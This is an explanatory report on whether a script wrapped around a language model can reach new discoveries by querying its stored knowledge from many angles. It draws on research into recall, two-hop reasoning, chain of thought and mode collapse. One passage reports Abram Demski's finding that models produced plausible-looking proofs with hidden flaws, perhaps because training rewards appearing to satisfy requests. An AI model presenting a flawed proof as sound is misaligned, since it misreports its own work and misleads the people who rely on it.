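# Can a scaffolded language model solve new problems by searching its own knowledge from several angles?

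## The proposal and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that continues whatever text it receives. Its developers train it on a large share of what people have written, more than any one person has read, and it can produce facts and methods from almost every field. In April 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, asked two guests why models that had memorised so much had not made a single discovery. He gave the example of someone who found a migraine treatment after noticing that a shortage of magnesium has an effect in the brain that resembles a migraine. Patel argued that a person who had memorised the whole internet ought to find links of this kind. The record has since changed. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) put some AI results on a par with those in professional mathematics journals, and by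 August 2026 the AI evaluation group METR, in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, took it as given that language models could make new discoveries in many domains.

Patel's question is still a good place to start, because people who replied to it identified different missing pieces. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) printed an earlier wording in February 2025, with a comment by the economist Tyler Cowen. He recalled answering in 2023, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them," but by 2025 he found this less clear. Taken literally, his 2023 answer is a research proposal. If a model already holds the parts of a discovery and lacks only the question that would bring them together, a program that asks many different questions might find it.

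Patel's guests, the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, came close to describing such a program. Alexander first objected that people miss connections too. English speakers use "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps" without noticing their shared old root for luck, although the link seems obvious once they see it in a dictionary. Patel answered with the example of David Anthony, who noticed that languages in India and Europe share their words for wheel and cart, inferred from the age of those technologies that the languages descend from one group of people, and waited about a decade for the genetic evidence. Alexander doubted that this was a feat of memory and thought Anthony had applied good rules of thumb for years and eventually got lucky. A machine version would be a script that goes through combinations of words, writes the similar ones on a scratch pad, and looks more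 closely at any type with many entries.

Alexander thought nobody had tried this, and he expected it to run into a combinatorial explosion. A store of n facts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million facts give about 500 billion pairs, and a program that compared one pair per second would take roughly 16,000 years. Any workable version needs a way to pick promising questions, much as a chess engine examines only some of the possible moves.

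Kokotajlo listed three possible reasons for the lack of discoveries: hardly anyone had seriously built a script for the purpose, the models might still be too small, and nobody had trained them to make connections. Patel thought Google DeepMind had tried the script, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might have. When a 2026 system solves an open problem, the reason may be the script, a larger model or different training. METR mentions a change in training as one possible explanation of what has happened since Patel asked. Developers used to rely mostly on text that people had written, but they now also train models against results that a computer can verify.

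### What a model stores and what one question draws out

A language model is a network of simple units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the other. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, the weights are random at first, and training adjusts them gradually until the network responds usefully to its input. The trained weights then contain everything the model has learned. This information is spread across the whole network, so users can't look up a single fact in the weights. In practice, they get information out by giving the model text and reading its output. In this report, "stored knowledge" means what a model can produce from its weights alone, without search tools or supplied documents.

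In ordinary use, a model's weights don't change after training ends, even when a user praises an answer. If the model produces a brilliant remark in one chat session, a later session won't include it unless someone pastes it in.

A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to a model. The context is all the text available to the model during one call, including the prompt, any accompanying documents and whatever the model has written so far. Given a context, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The computer draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and draws again. This process is called sampling, and it is why two calls with the same prompt can give different answers.

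Sampling alone can take many calls to find an unusual idea. If an idea has probability p of appearing in one answer, the chance of seeing it at least once in k independent calls is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose the obvious wording of a question gives a useful idea a one in a thousand chance of appearing in each answer. The chance of seeing it in a hundred calls is then about 10%. If another wording raises the probability to one in twenty, the chance rises to more than 99%. The proposal depends on shifts of this kind, but whether real changes of wording produce shifts nearly this large is an empirical question.

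An angle is a way of posing a problem to the model that changes which stored knowledge it uses. It can be a field, a role, a method, an analogy or a representation. A question about a bridge that hums in the wind could become a fluid dynamics problem, a question for a flute maker, or an equation that doesn't mention the bridge. Two prompts that look very different count as one angle if they draw out the same facts, and nobody can tell whether they do from the prompts alone.

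### The script around the model

A scaffold is the program around a language model that writes its prompts, stores its outputs and decides the next call. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests for AI systems, calls it a harness. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, gives two familiar examples. ChatGPT's memory feature carries facts about a user into later conversations, and GitHub Copilot lets a model's output change the files of a software project. A scaffold for new problems would run a loop:

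```
1  choose an angle on the problem, in the light of the notes so far
2  ask the model about the problem from that angle, several times
3  combine the answers with each other and with the notes
4  judge the resulting ideas
5  store the best ideas, and the reasons the others failed, in the notes
6  repeat from line 1 until a solution passes or the budget runs out
```

Suppose the problem is a clinic where patients wait two hours. Line 1 might select the mathematics of queues on one pass and a restaurant kitchen on the next. The selection could also be random, as in Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming*, which draws random pairs of concepts. Line 2 restates the problem in the selected terms. Line 3 might combine a cook's habit of starting the slowest dish first with an analysis of where the queue forms, and suggest taking blood samples before patients see the doctor.

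Line 4 depends heavily on the problem. Mathematics and programming often allow an exact checker, a program or formal proof system that decides whether a candidate solution is correct. The clinic does not allow one, so the scaffold must use a model judge, a language model that rates the candidates and may rate them badly. The loop needs line 5 to build on its earlier results. Because the weights do not change, the results of one pass can influence the next only if the scaffold places them in the context.

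Seth Herd described the idea before Patel asked his question, in the April 2023 post *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*. He compared a bare language model to a person with excellent automatic language but no executive function and no episodic memory. Psychologists use "executive function" for the ways the brain directs its own processing, such as setting subgoals, noticing failure and switching to another plan. Episodic memory is the recall of particular past experiences. Herd, who by his own account had spent some twenty years studying the brain mechanisms of executive function, observed that the user supplies this function in an ordinary chat. The user has the goal, writes the prompt, evaluates the reply and tries another prompt if the reply is poor. A script can take over these jobs. Herd compared the context to working memory, and the files that the script saves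 and searches to episodic memory. LessWrong's *Language model cognitive architecture* lists "scaffold agents" as another name for such systems.

One passage of Herd's post closely resembles the six lines above. He wrote that executive function can focus on different aspects of a situation, that each focus can cue varied but relevant ideas, and that further calls to the model can pick out the ideas worth pursuing. He was arguing by analogy and called much of the argument speculative. AutoGPT, the best-known system of the time, often went round in circles or lost track of its task. Part of the argument is also out of date. Herd wrote that a model must decide in a single pass and cannot stop to think, but current models write out long intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some of the work he gave to the script now happens inside one call. Goedecke similarly observes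 that developers sometimes train a scaffold's functions into the model itself. How much a script adds therefore depends on the model inside it, and a result from 2023 or 2025 may not carry over to other models.

Goedecke began from the same puzzle as Patel. He considered whether training on existing text holds models back, but thought they lacked scaffolding, and a rough prototype somewhat encouraged him. His later post, *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, complicates this view. By the time he wrote it, language models had gone from producing a few mathematical results in 2024 and 2025 to producing many in 2026, often in response to very plain prompts. In the case he describes, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos for a cryptographic breakthrough and came back every few hours to insist on a hard problem, because the model tended to give up.

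This can count for or against the proposal. A strong model may produce its own angles once somebody keeps it going, which would make a list of them unnecessary. Or the persistent user may have been running lines 4 and 6 of the loop by hand. METR cautions that, in either case, a generic prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the solution.

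### Three grades of novelty

"New" covers very different achievements, and much disagreement about what AI can do comes from leaving the word undefined. A **new instance** is a known method applied to an unseen case. A cook who knows how to make risotto produces a new instance when she makes it with a vegetable she has never used before. A **new combination** joins known ideas for the first time, as when somebody first put wheels on a suitcase. A **new concept** is an idea that nobody had formed before. Zero was once a new concept, because somebody had to start treating "nothing" as a number that one can add and multiply.

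The boundaries between the grades are not sharp, since one can describe almost any concept, including zero, as a combination of older ones. Still, the grades mark a difference that people in the field recognise. Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics videos of 3Blue1Brown, made a similar distinction in mid-2026 in Patel's interview *Grant Sanderson*. He described how the number theorist Hugh Montgomery had a formula for the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is central to a famous unsolved problem, and the physicist Freeman Dyson recognised the expression from the mathematics of atomic nuclei. Sanderson thought that language models should be good at making connections of this sort, since they have expert knowledge of both fields.

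He contrasted this with Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof connects two large bodies of theory. Mathematicians had to build both "mountains" before anyone could ask the question that links them. To Sanderson, building a new mountain seemed to take a different kind of skill from the one models now have. In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) sorted that year's AI results in a way that roughly fits, into counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove and new applications of known techniques. The applications are new instances or new combinations. A counterexample is harder to place, because it may come from routine search or from a construction nobody had imagined.

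### Three claims

The conversation about Patel's question mixed several claims together, and later arguments often do the same. The magnesium example requires only one success. Alexander's remark that a well-guided system could equal humans is a comparison, and a much stronger claim. The rest of this report examines three claims separately, because evidence for one can have no bearing on the others.

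The most modest claim is that the loop solves some new problems. One verified case is enough to support it, provided that the problem was open and the solution did not come from the model's training text or an expert's help. Crediting the loop with the solution also requires a matched budget, a comparison in which every system gets the same model, amount of computation and tools, to test whether the model would have succeeded without the loop.

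A stronger claim is that the loop matches a human expert who has the same time and information. A list of successes cannot establish this, because it usually leaves out the failed attempts and the people who chose the problems. "The same time" is also hard to define, because a scaffold can make thousands of parallel calls while an expert works for an hour.

The strongest claim is that the loop matches people on every grade of novelty, and failure on one grade would refute it. Excellent results on one grade are weak evidence of how the loop performs on the others. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) remarked that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, the seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, but could not be his video editor. The claim about mathematics is a podcast host's aside, not a verified result.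 Still, the contrast shows why someone can readily accept the most modest claim and reject the strongest.

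## How questions from different angles reach stored knowledge

Asking from another angle can help only if the model has stored useful knowledge that the obvious question doesn't retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with simple facts. When a model gives a wrong answer, an ordinary quiz score doesn't show whether the fact is missing from the model's weights or is stored there but not retrieved by the question.

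### Facts that a model holds but does not produce

Calderon and colleagues tested whether models had stored facts without examining their weights, because the companies behind the strongest models don't release them. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they gave the model the text just before the answer and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. This resembles the context in which the fact probably appeared in the training data. A fact counted as stored if most of the model's gradable answers to either task were correct. The researchers then removed the surrounding text and asked four plain questions, with two wordings in each of two directions. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it passed all four.

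Thirteen models produced more than four million answers. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer without a chain of thought. The recall test is strict, because a model fails on a fact it can produce in only one direction. The storage test may be too generous, because the preceding text can contain clues, although the researchers tried to choose facts that a model could not guess. Both choices make the gap between storage and recall look larger, but the scoring of recall would have to be much more lenient to eliminate it.

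Larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts missing from the weights fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest. Failures to recall stored facts rose over the same range, reaching a peak of 40% when the models answered without a chain of thought.

Obscure facts are especially hard to retrieve, even when a model has stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones. This matters for finding new combinations because people have had more chances to connect well-known facts with each other.

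Recall also depends on the direction of the question. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse". A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails when a question starts from B. For example, it might correctly answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to say which band played its first gig there. The effect has shrunk but not disappeared. In the 2026 test, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the direction of the original text and 74% in reverse. Calderon and colleagues also found that the disadvantage vanished in multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the models had stored the association but could not always produce the answer without seeing it.

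A script can use both results. In Patel's migraine example, it could prompt the model for the causes of migraines and, in a separate call, for conditions that resemble the effects of a magnesium shortage. It could also give the model a list of candidates to choose from.

Rewording a question appears to affect recall much less than changing its direction or the text around it. The same researchers compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's phrasing with more natural versions and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests. The tests compared overall performance, so some facts may have become easier to recall while others became harder, and they didn't include roles or analogies. Even so, a script that only paraphrases its question probably won't reach much new knowledge.

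### Thinking longer and trying again

When models trained to think wrote a chain of thought, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. For GPT-5, this cut the gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2. Thinking seems to have helped the models retrieve these facts, since a question about where Oasis first played leaves nothing to work out. If the models had been deriving or guessing the answers, thinking should also have helped with facts they had not stored, but it recovered only 5–20% of those.

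Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied the same puzzle in *Thinking to Recall* and found that thinking let models give answers that were otherwise effectively out of reach. They found that the extra text gives the model more computation before it has to answer, and that the related facts it writes down can prime it to recall the fact it needs. But when a model invented a fact in its chain of thought, its final answer was more likely to be false. Giving priority to chains without invented facts improved accuracy. A scaffold that saves notes between calls could make this problem worse, because one false note would be in the context of every later call.

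Models don't always think in the way that best helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of trivia questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The comparison showed that the models don't think about trivia as well as they can by default, although they need no such instruction for mathematics and coding. Further training that rewarded correct answers taught them to search their own knowledge better.

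The simplest alternative to trying a new angle is to ask the same question again. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared the knowledge inside models with the knowledge that appears in their outputs, and described an extreme case in which a model has perfect internal knowledge of an answer but is very unlikely to generate it even once in repeated attempts. Asking again is little help in such a case. A new angle might make the answer more likely to appear, but the existence of hidden answers does not show that it would.

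### Joining two facts

Most new ideas need more than one fact. Researchers study the simplest case with two-hop questions, such as "In which city is the club where Oasis played its first gig?" The model has to get from the band to the club, then from the club to the city. The club, which the question never names, is called the bridge.

In 2023, Press and colleagues named the "compositionality gap", in which a model answers two single questions correctly but fails on the question that combines them. Language models process text in a series of layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that later researchers looked inside the networks and found that a model often retrieves the bridge, the first answer that the second step needs, but its higher layers don't use it. The model can therefore fail to connect two facts even when both are available.

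A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't necessarily show that a model combined two facts, because the training text may have stated the answer outright. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and Korbak (2024) avoided this problem by training models, including GPT-4o and a small Llama 3 model, on invented facts. Without writing out intermediate steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts. They could succeed when one fact was invented and the other came from their ordinary training, and they also succeeded when both facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt.

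These are old models, and Balesni and Korbak left open how the ability changes with size. The last result is still the most useful one for a scaffold, because even these models connected two facts when both were in one context. A scaffold can retrieve the facts in separate calls and then put them in the same context. But it must first pick the right two facts, so Alexander's worry about the number of combinations still applies.

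### Why written steps lead to new conclusions

A chain of thought adds no data about the world, so it is not obvious why it should improve answers. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) proposed in *Why think step by step?* that it helps because of how training text is organised. A document usually covers a few closely related topics. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France probably doesn't mention the climate of Paris. A model asked for the climate of France's capital does better if it first writes "Paris", because each step then links topics that appeared together in training.

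Suppose that a model wants the probability of C given A, but A and C never appeared together. Both appeared with a third thing, B. If C depends on A only through B, then

P(C|A) = Σ_B P(C|B) P(B|A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Say that A is heavy rain in the hills, B is a high river, and C is a closed ferry. Weather reports link the rain to the river, and ferry notices link the river to closures, but no text links the rain to the ferry. After heavy rain, the river is high with probability 0.8. The ferry closes with probability 0.9 when the river is high and 0.1 when it is not. Then

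P(C|A) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

A model that could not make the connection might use the ferry's overall closure rate. If the river is high half of the time, that rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Reasoning about the river's level raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.74, a result that appeared in no text.

The sum is correct only if C depends on A only through B. If rain also brought fog, and fog closed the ferry too, the sum would miss part of rain's effect. Predictions also weaken as chains get longer. Suppose a closed ferry leads to an empty island market with probability 0.9, and an open one with probability 0.1. Heavy rain then predicts an empty market with probability 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.692. Ten such links after the ferry, instead of one, would lower the probability to about 0.53, close to chance. Mathematical proofs don't weaken this way because each valid step is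 certain.

Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this advantage for a simple chain of variables. They assumed that the model sees only neighbouring pairs in training, and that a penalty pulls all its estimates towards treating every outcome as equally likely. The direct estimate for a pair the model never saw then contains no information. The estimate through intermediate steps mixes the true probability, with weight λ, and the uninformed guess, with weight 1 − λ. Its squared error is (1 − λ)² times that of the direct estimate, or 16% of it if λ is 0.6.

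They then tested the idea by training small language models from scratch. They built ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another, and trained each model on a million samples from one world. Each sample showed only a neighbourhood of connected variables. In each world they also chose 25 strongly related pairs and never showed both members of a pair in the same sample. After training, they gave the model the value of one member and compared its estimate for the other with the true probability.

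When the training samples were local in this way, models did clearly better with intermediate steps than with direct answers. They did almost equally well whether the researchers supplied the right steps or the models chose their own, but irrelevant steps did not help. Steps brought little benefit when the samples showed nearly all the variables at once. When the samples grouped variables that had little to do with one another, the models lacked reliable links to connect. Models that failed tended to give the overall rate, like the 0.5 in the ferry example. A model trained on nearly complete samples, including the tested pairs, needed more than three times as much training to do as well with direct answers as a locally trained model did with steps it chose itself.

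The experiment gives a reason to ask about a problem several times. When the model writes one chain about the ferry, it assumes the river is either high or low and then estimates 0.9 or 0.1. Only the average over many chains comes close to 0.74. The researchers averaged ten chains and found much larger errors when they averaged very few.

Irrelevant steps did not help, which suggests that a question from a distant field helps only if it leads to something that lies between the problem and its solution. The artificial worlds also leave out a large part of discovery, because the researchers told the model which variable to predict. Someone treating a migraine patient does not know that the target is magnesium, and has to find both the target and the steps that lead to it.

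### Conclusions a model draws during training

A model doesn't always need written steps to reach conclusions that its texts don't state. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether training itself can combine scattered evidence into a conclusion. They trained GPT-3.5 further on statements giving the distance or compass direction between five unnamed cities and known ones, with about 5,000 statements for each unnamed city. One label, "City 50337", stood for Paris. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single statement would reveal the answer, and added noise to the distances.

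They then asked the model which city the label stood for, with none of the distances in the context and no chain of thought. It named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use the city's identity to pick out a typical food from there. When the other options were foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct food an average probability of 57%.

Other tasks gave similar results. After training on inputs and outputs of unnamed arithmetic functions, the model could often write out the function, even one like x + 883 that was unlikely to have appeared in its earlier training. It could also invert functions, which seems to conflict with the reversal curse. The researchers suggested that arithmetic follows rules the model could already invert, while a link between two names is arbitrary. In a third task, models learned from the results of individual coin flips. A statistician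 would need at least 122 flips to tell a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads from one with a 0.8 chance at 90% confidence. Using the probabilities the models assigned, the researchers correctly sorted 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4.

The researchers called the ability unreliable. The models struggled with more complicated functions and were only slightly better than the baseline at composing two of them. The researchers ran these experiments in 2024, on datasets made for the purpose and with models that are now far behind the best.

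The comparison with prompting is at least as important for a scaffold. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its context instead of training it on them, and it essentially failed on the cities task. They did not let it think step by step, so current models might well do better. Still, training can build conclusions into the weights that a well-chosen question can later bring out. A script that leaves the weights unchanged has to combine any further information in the context.

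The AI safety researcher Abram Demski saw the experiment as evidence that a model contains a picture of the world "triangulated from diffuse information", which could include insights that no text states. He repeated a rumour about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. In the story, a language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that fixed it, and the chemist could not find the idea anywhere, even after he knew what to search for. Demski was asking whether anyone could confirm the story, so it is weak evidence. He also pointed out that people already knew the answer was Paris, which is the main weakness of the city experiment.

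### Two ceilings

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi and Demski debated whether very powerful AI was likely within a few years, and Demski offered two ways to describe how far a model could get by combining what it already knows. The "deductive closure" of human knowledge, an idea he credited to a participant called TJ, contains every conclusion that follows from some combination of things people already know. The "inductive closure" adds whatever one can reasonably infer from patterns in that knowledge, then everything that follows from the additions, and so on. The ferry estimate illustrates a deductive step, if one allows conclusions that are only probable, and the unnamed city illustrates an inductive one.

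Both ceilings are extremely high. The deductive closure of the accepted axioms of mathematics includes every theorem that anyone could prove from them, however long the proof. Taken literally, the deductive closure of human writing would include every statement, true or false, because human writing contains contradictions and in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The ceilings therefore describe what the ingredients permit, not how long the search would take or whether a given model could carry it out.

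Demski doubted that models like those of the time could reach even the first ceiling. In conversations about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, a model explained textbook material without any mistakes he could find, but made basic errors when he asked for a slightly unusual application. When he asked for proofs of new theorems, the proofs typically looked plausible but contained a hidden flaw, usually a step that assumed the conclusion. The flaws were harder to spot in proofs from newer versions.

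He considered two explanations. Developers train models to give people what they ask for, which may lead a model to produce something that looks like a proof instead of admitting that it has none. Better training could fix that. Or the models may handle only cases close to those in their training text, which would be a deeper limit. He had not tried the category theory conversations with reasoning models, but the reasoning models he had used still produced flawed proofs. The journal-level mathematics of 2026 is evidence against such a limit being fixed, at least for proofs.

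Demski had cited the city experiment as a sign that models are a little creative. Tsvi made a more basic objection, that the experiment shows a model attaching a new label to an idea it already has. He argued that a child largely works out the concept of a chair alone before learning the word, and that models do not learn this way. In terms of the three grades of novelty, he granted that models can find a new name for Paris but saw no sign of a new concept.

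He also observed that mathematicians rarely write down their false starts, so the papers used to train a model contain the results but very little of the search. Training on problems with checkable answers may supply part of what is missing, because developers can reward any chain of thought that leads to a correct solution, including steps that no author recorded. Researchers still disagree about whether this produces new concepts or only better combinations of existing ones.

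### Puzzles that test the connection

The experiments so far used trivia, invented facts and artificial worlds. *CresOWLve* (Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles that people had written for one another. They come from "What? Where? When?", a Russian quiz show in which teams of six have one minute to agree on an answer. One puzzle describes a gift that French craftsmen made for Thomas Jefferson from African materials. It is missing two elements, which somebody may have removed to avoid embarrassing the representative of a young republic. The answer is the white and black kings of a chess set. The model had relevant facts about Jefferson and the materials, which it correctly identified as ebony and ivory, but it did not recognize the gift as a chess set and answered "chains and shackles".

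The researchers collected 3,789 questions and removed those that needed pictures or objects, depended heavily on Russian language and culture, or failed a manual check. They translated the rest into English. An automatic classification then split the remaining 2,413 into 352 factual questions and 2,061 that needed a creative connection.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models tested, answering 76% of the creative questions correctly in English and 86% in Russian. The Russian score is less trustworthy. On questions the model had solved only in Russian, it picked out the original wording from altered versions 73% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice, which suggests that it had seen the puzzles in training. Switching thinking from off to a medium setting raised GPT-5.4's English score from 21% to 53%.

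Every model did worse on the creative questions than on the factual ones. The researchers matched the two groups of questions in size and difficulty, and in English the gap still ranged from 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 17 for Mistral Large 3. Ismayilzada and colleagues concluded that models often retrieve the relevant knowledge but fail to connect it. The evidence supports this for many models, but the gap is small for the strongest one, and people agreed only moderately on which questions were creative. The researchers also did not check whether the model knew each fact in each puzzle.

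A small pilot study checked whether a model can fail a puzzle even when it has the relevant facts stored. A model wrote two versions of each puzzle, one that stated the facts directly and one that hid them behind metaphors. Gemini 3 Flash identified the German journalist Günter Wallraff from the names of two prizes. When the puzzle instead described him as a man who masks himself and hinted at the people the prizes were named after, it answered with the Mexican rebel leader Subcomandante Marcos. In seven of 100 candidate puzzles, the direct version was solved and the disguised one was not. No one checked whether people could solve the disguised versions, so some may be bad puzzles. The pilot shows that a model can have the facts stored and still miss the connection, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often this happens.

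The error analysis tentatively supports the same conclusion. The researchers read 150 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Flash, defined seven types of error, and had a program label the rest. Across the best models, missed connections and misread clues were the most common types, while invented facts were rare. But the types overlap. The paper classifies the chess answer as an invented fact, for example, although a missed connection would describe it equally well.

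Neither the number of fields involved in a puzzle nor the distance between them predicted how hard it was. So a script can't assume that more distant fields will lead to the connection that a direct question misses. In some wrong answers, the model found the right concept while thinking but then replaced it with another, so a new angle would have added nothing.

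## How a script produces different angles

Asking a question again helps only if the new answers differ from the old ones. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives the chance of at least one success in k tries, assumes the tries are independent. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try. The chance that at least one of a hundred independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, about 63%. But if the model writes ten different attempts and repeats each ten times, the hundred tries count as only ten, and the chance drops to 1 − 0.99^10, about 10%.

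Suppose instead that the problem has 20 possible angles. One gives a 20% chance of success per try and the other 19 give none, so the average is still 1%. Trying each angle five times uses the same hundred calls and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. A script that picked one angle at random and used all hundred calls on it would succeed about 5% of the time, because 19 of the 20 angles never work.

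Angles therefore help when they change the approach, but just rewording the question adds calls without helping. Even a change of approach can waste calls. If the obvious question has a 20% chance of success on each try and the other angles have none, asking it a hundred times is almost certain to succeed at least once. Spreading those tries evenly over 20 angles, including the obvious one, lowers the chance to 67%.

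### Why a model repeats itself

"Mode collapse" is a trained model's tendency to give nearly the same answer on repeated tries. It is easy to measure in Game of 24, a puzzle where the player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. In *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 204 of these puzzles, each with at least four different solutions. They counted 7 × 5 − 10 − 1 and 7 × 5 − (10 + 1) as the same solution because only the notation differs.

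Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 96% of its answers right, but its 16 answers to each puzzle covered only 62% of the possible solutions on average. If a model were equally likely to pick each solution, 15 correct answers would cover, on average, about 99% of the solutions to a puzzle with four and 83% for a puzzle with nine.

Using models from different companies may not produce different angles. *PRISM* (2026) cites work from 2025 which found that, on open-ended prompts, individual models repeated themselves and different models gave similar answers. It also cites work which found that repeated solution patterns limited the benefit of more samples in reasoning tasks with checkable answers.

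Mode collapse comes partly from the people who help train the models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually have annotators compare its answers, then train it further to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators systematically favour familiar text, a tendency the researchers call typicality bias. They found this bias in preference datasets and consider it a central cause of mode collapse. If two jokes are equally funny, annotators choose the more familiar one more often, and training then makes the model more likely to tell it.

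Models also lose variety when a program rewards every correct answer equally, so taste can't explain the whole effect. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) analysed this case mathematically in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*. They represented a model's behaviour on one prompt as the probability of each complete solution it could write. They then examined how three common kinds of training change the probabilities of two correct solutions, a and b.

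In STaR, a model trains on its own correct solutions. Under their analysis, the two probabilities obey

d/dt log(p_a / p_b) = (p_a − p_b) / ρ

where ρ is the total probability of all correct solutions. Suppose a has probability 0.3, b has 0.2, and there are no other correct solutions. The right-hand side is then 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so a gains on b. As the gap widens, the right-hand side rises towards 1 and a gains faster. A small lead that arose by chance ends with a taking almost everything, although b is just as correct.

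For GRPO, which scores each answer against the average of a group, the right-hand side is zero, so it doesn't favour either solution. But each training step uses only a small sample of answers. A solution that happens to be missing from a few samples becomes less likely, and over many steps it can disappear by chance, much as a harmless gene variant can die out in a small population.

DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, pushes the preferred solutions towards equal probability. It treats each differently worded text as a separate solution, so one method can still dominate. If nine texts express the same method in different words and a tenth uses another method, making all ten equally likely gives the second method only 10% of the probability.

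Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar call this result the diversity decay theorem and limit it to these three algorithms. They tested it in a simulation with 12 possible solutions, eight of them correct and divided among three strategies. STaR settled on one solution almost at once. GRPO typically did so after about 4,700 steps with 16 answers per step, but with 64 it had not done so after 5,000 steps. The simulation contained no language model, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how fast a real model loses variety. They also proposed an extra reward for correct solutions that differ in substance. This reward kept all three strategies in the simulation, but only developers who train the model can add it.

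The theory describes the probabilities for one prompt at a time, so it doesn't rule out a script helping by using several prompts. Training can make a method very rare in responses to the obvious question but leave it common in responses to a different one.

### More randomness and longer lists

The simplest way to get more variety is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model more likely to choose less probable words. This affects every word, including those that have to be right, so it can also cause errors. Fang and colleagues raised the temperature from 1 to 1.5. In Game of 24, the coverage of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 62% to 67%, while Qwen3-8B's hardly changed. In a chemistry task where the models predicted the products of a reaction, both models produced fewer distinct molecules, and their quality scores fell by almost half. A third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B,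 answered Game of 24 correctly about 75% of the time at the lower temperature and less than 1% of the time at the higher one.

When a script asks for several answers in one call, the model has the earlier answers in its context as it writes the later ones, so it can avoid repeating them. In Verbalized Sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the script also asks the model to state a probability for each answer. For example, it might ask for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then draw one joke according to those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that in creative writing, this method produces 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct prompting.

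That baseline can't show whether stating probabilities helps more than asking for a list alone. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a prompt that simply asks for all the answers to a question. When the models could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers with GPT-4o, compared with 77.6% for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. A reworded version of the method did slightly better than the plain request with Llama and worse with GPT-4o. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for a list, so a script can probably leave out the probabilities.

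Both tests measured how varied the ideas were, not whether they solved problems. A list of a hundred ideas helps with a hard problem only if some of them lead to approaches the model would not otherwise have tried.

### Random pairs of concepts

Gwern's day-dreaming loop chooses its angles at random. It is based on the brain's default mode network, a set of regions that becomes active when a person isn't concentrating on anything. The script draws two random concepts from a store and prompts a model to find a connection between them that isn't obvious. The prompt suggests considering whether the concepts are analogous, are similar problems in different fields, combine into something new or contradict each other, and whether one could be a metaphor for the other. Using a second prompt, the script has a model score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The script adds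 the best results to the store so that later draws can combine them with other concepts.

Gwern argues that pairs are enough for most purposes. The loop can combine three ideas if any two of them make an interesting pair, because it can save that pair as a new concept and later join it to the third. The store also never runs out of combinations, because each saved idea can be paired with every concept already there. However, almost all of the pairs are useless. Gwern guesses, based on how people daydream, that the loop would cost at most roughly 20 times as much as ordinary use. Restricting the draw to concepts that look relevant would save money, but it might exclude the distant connections that the loop is meant to find.

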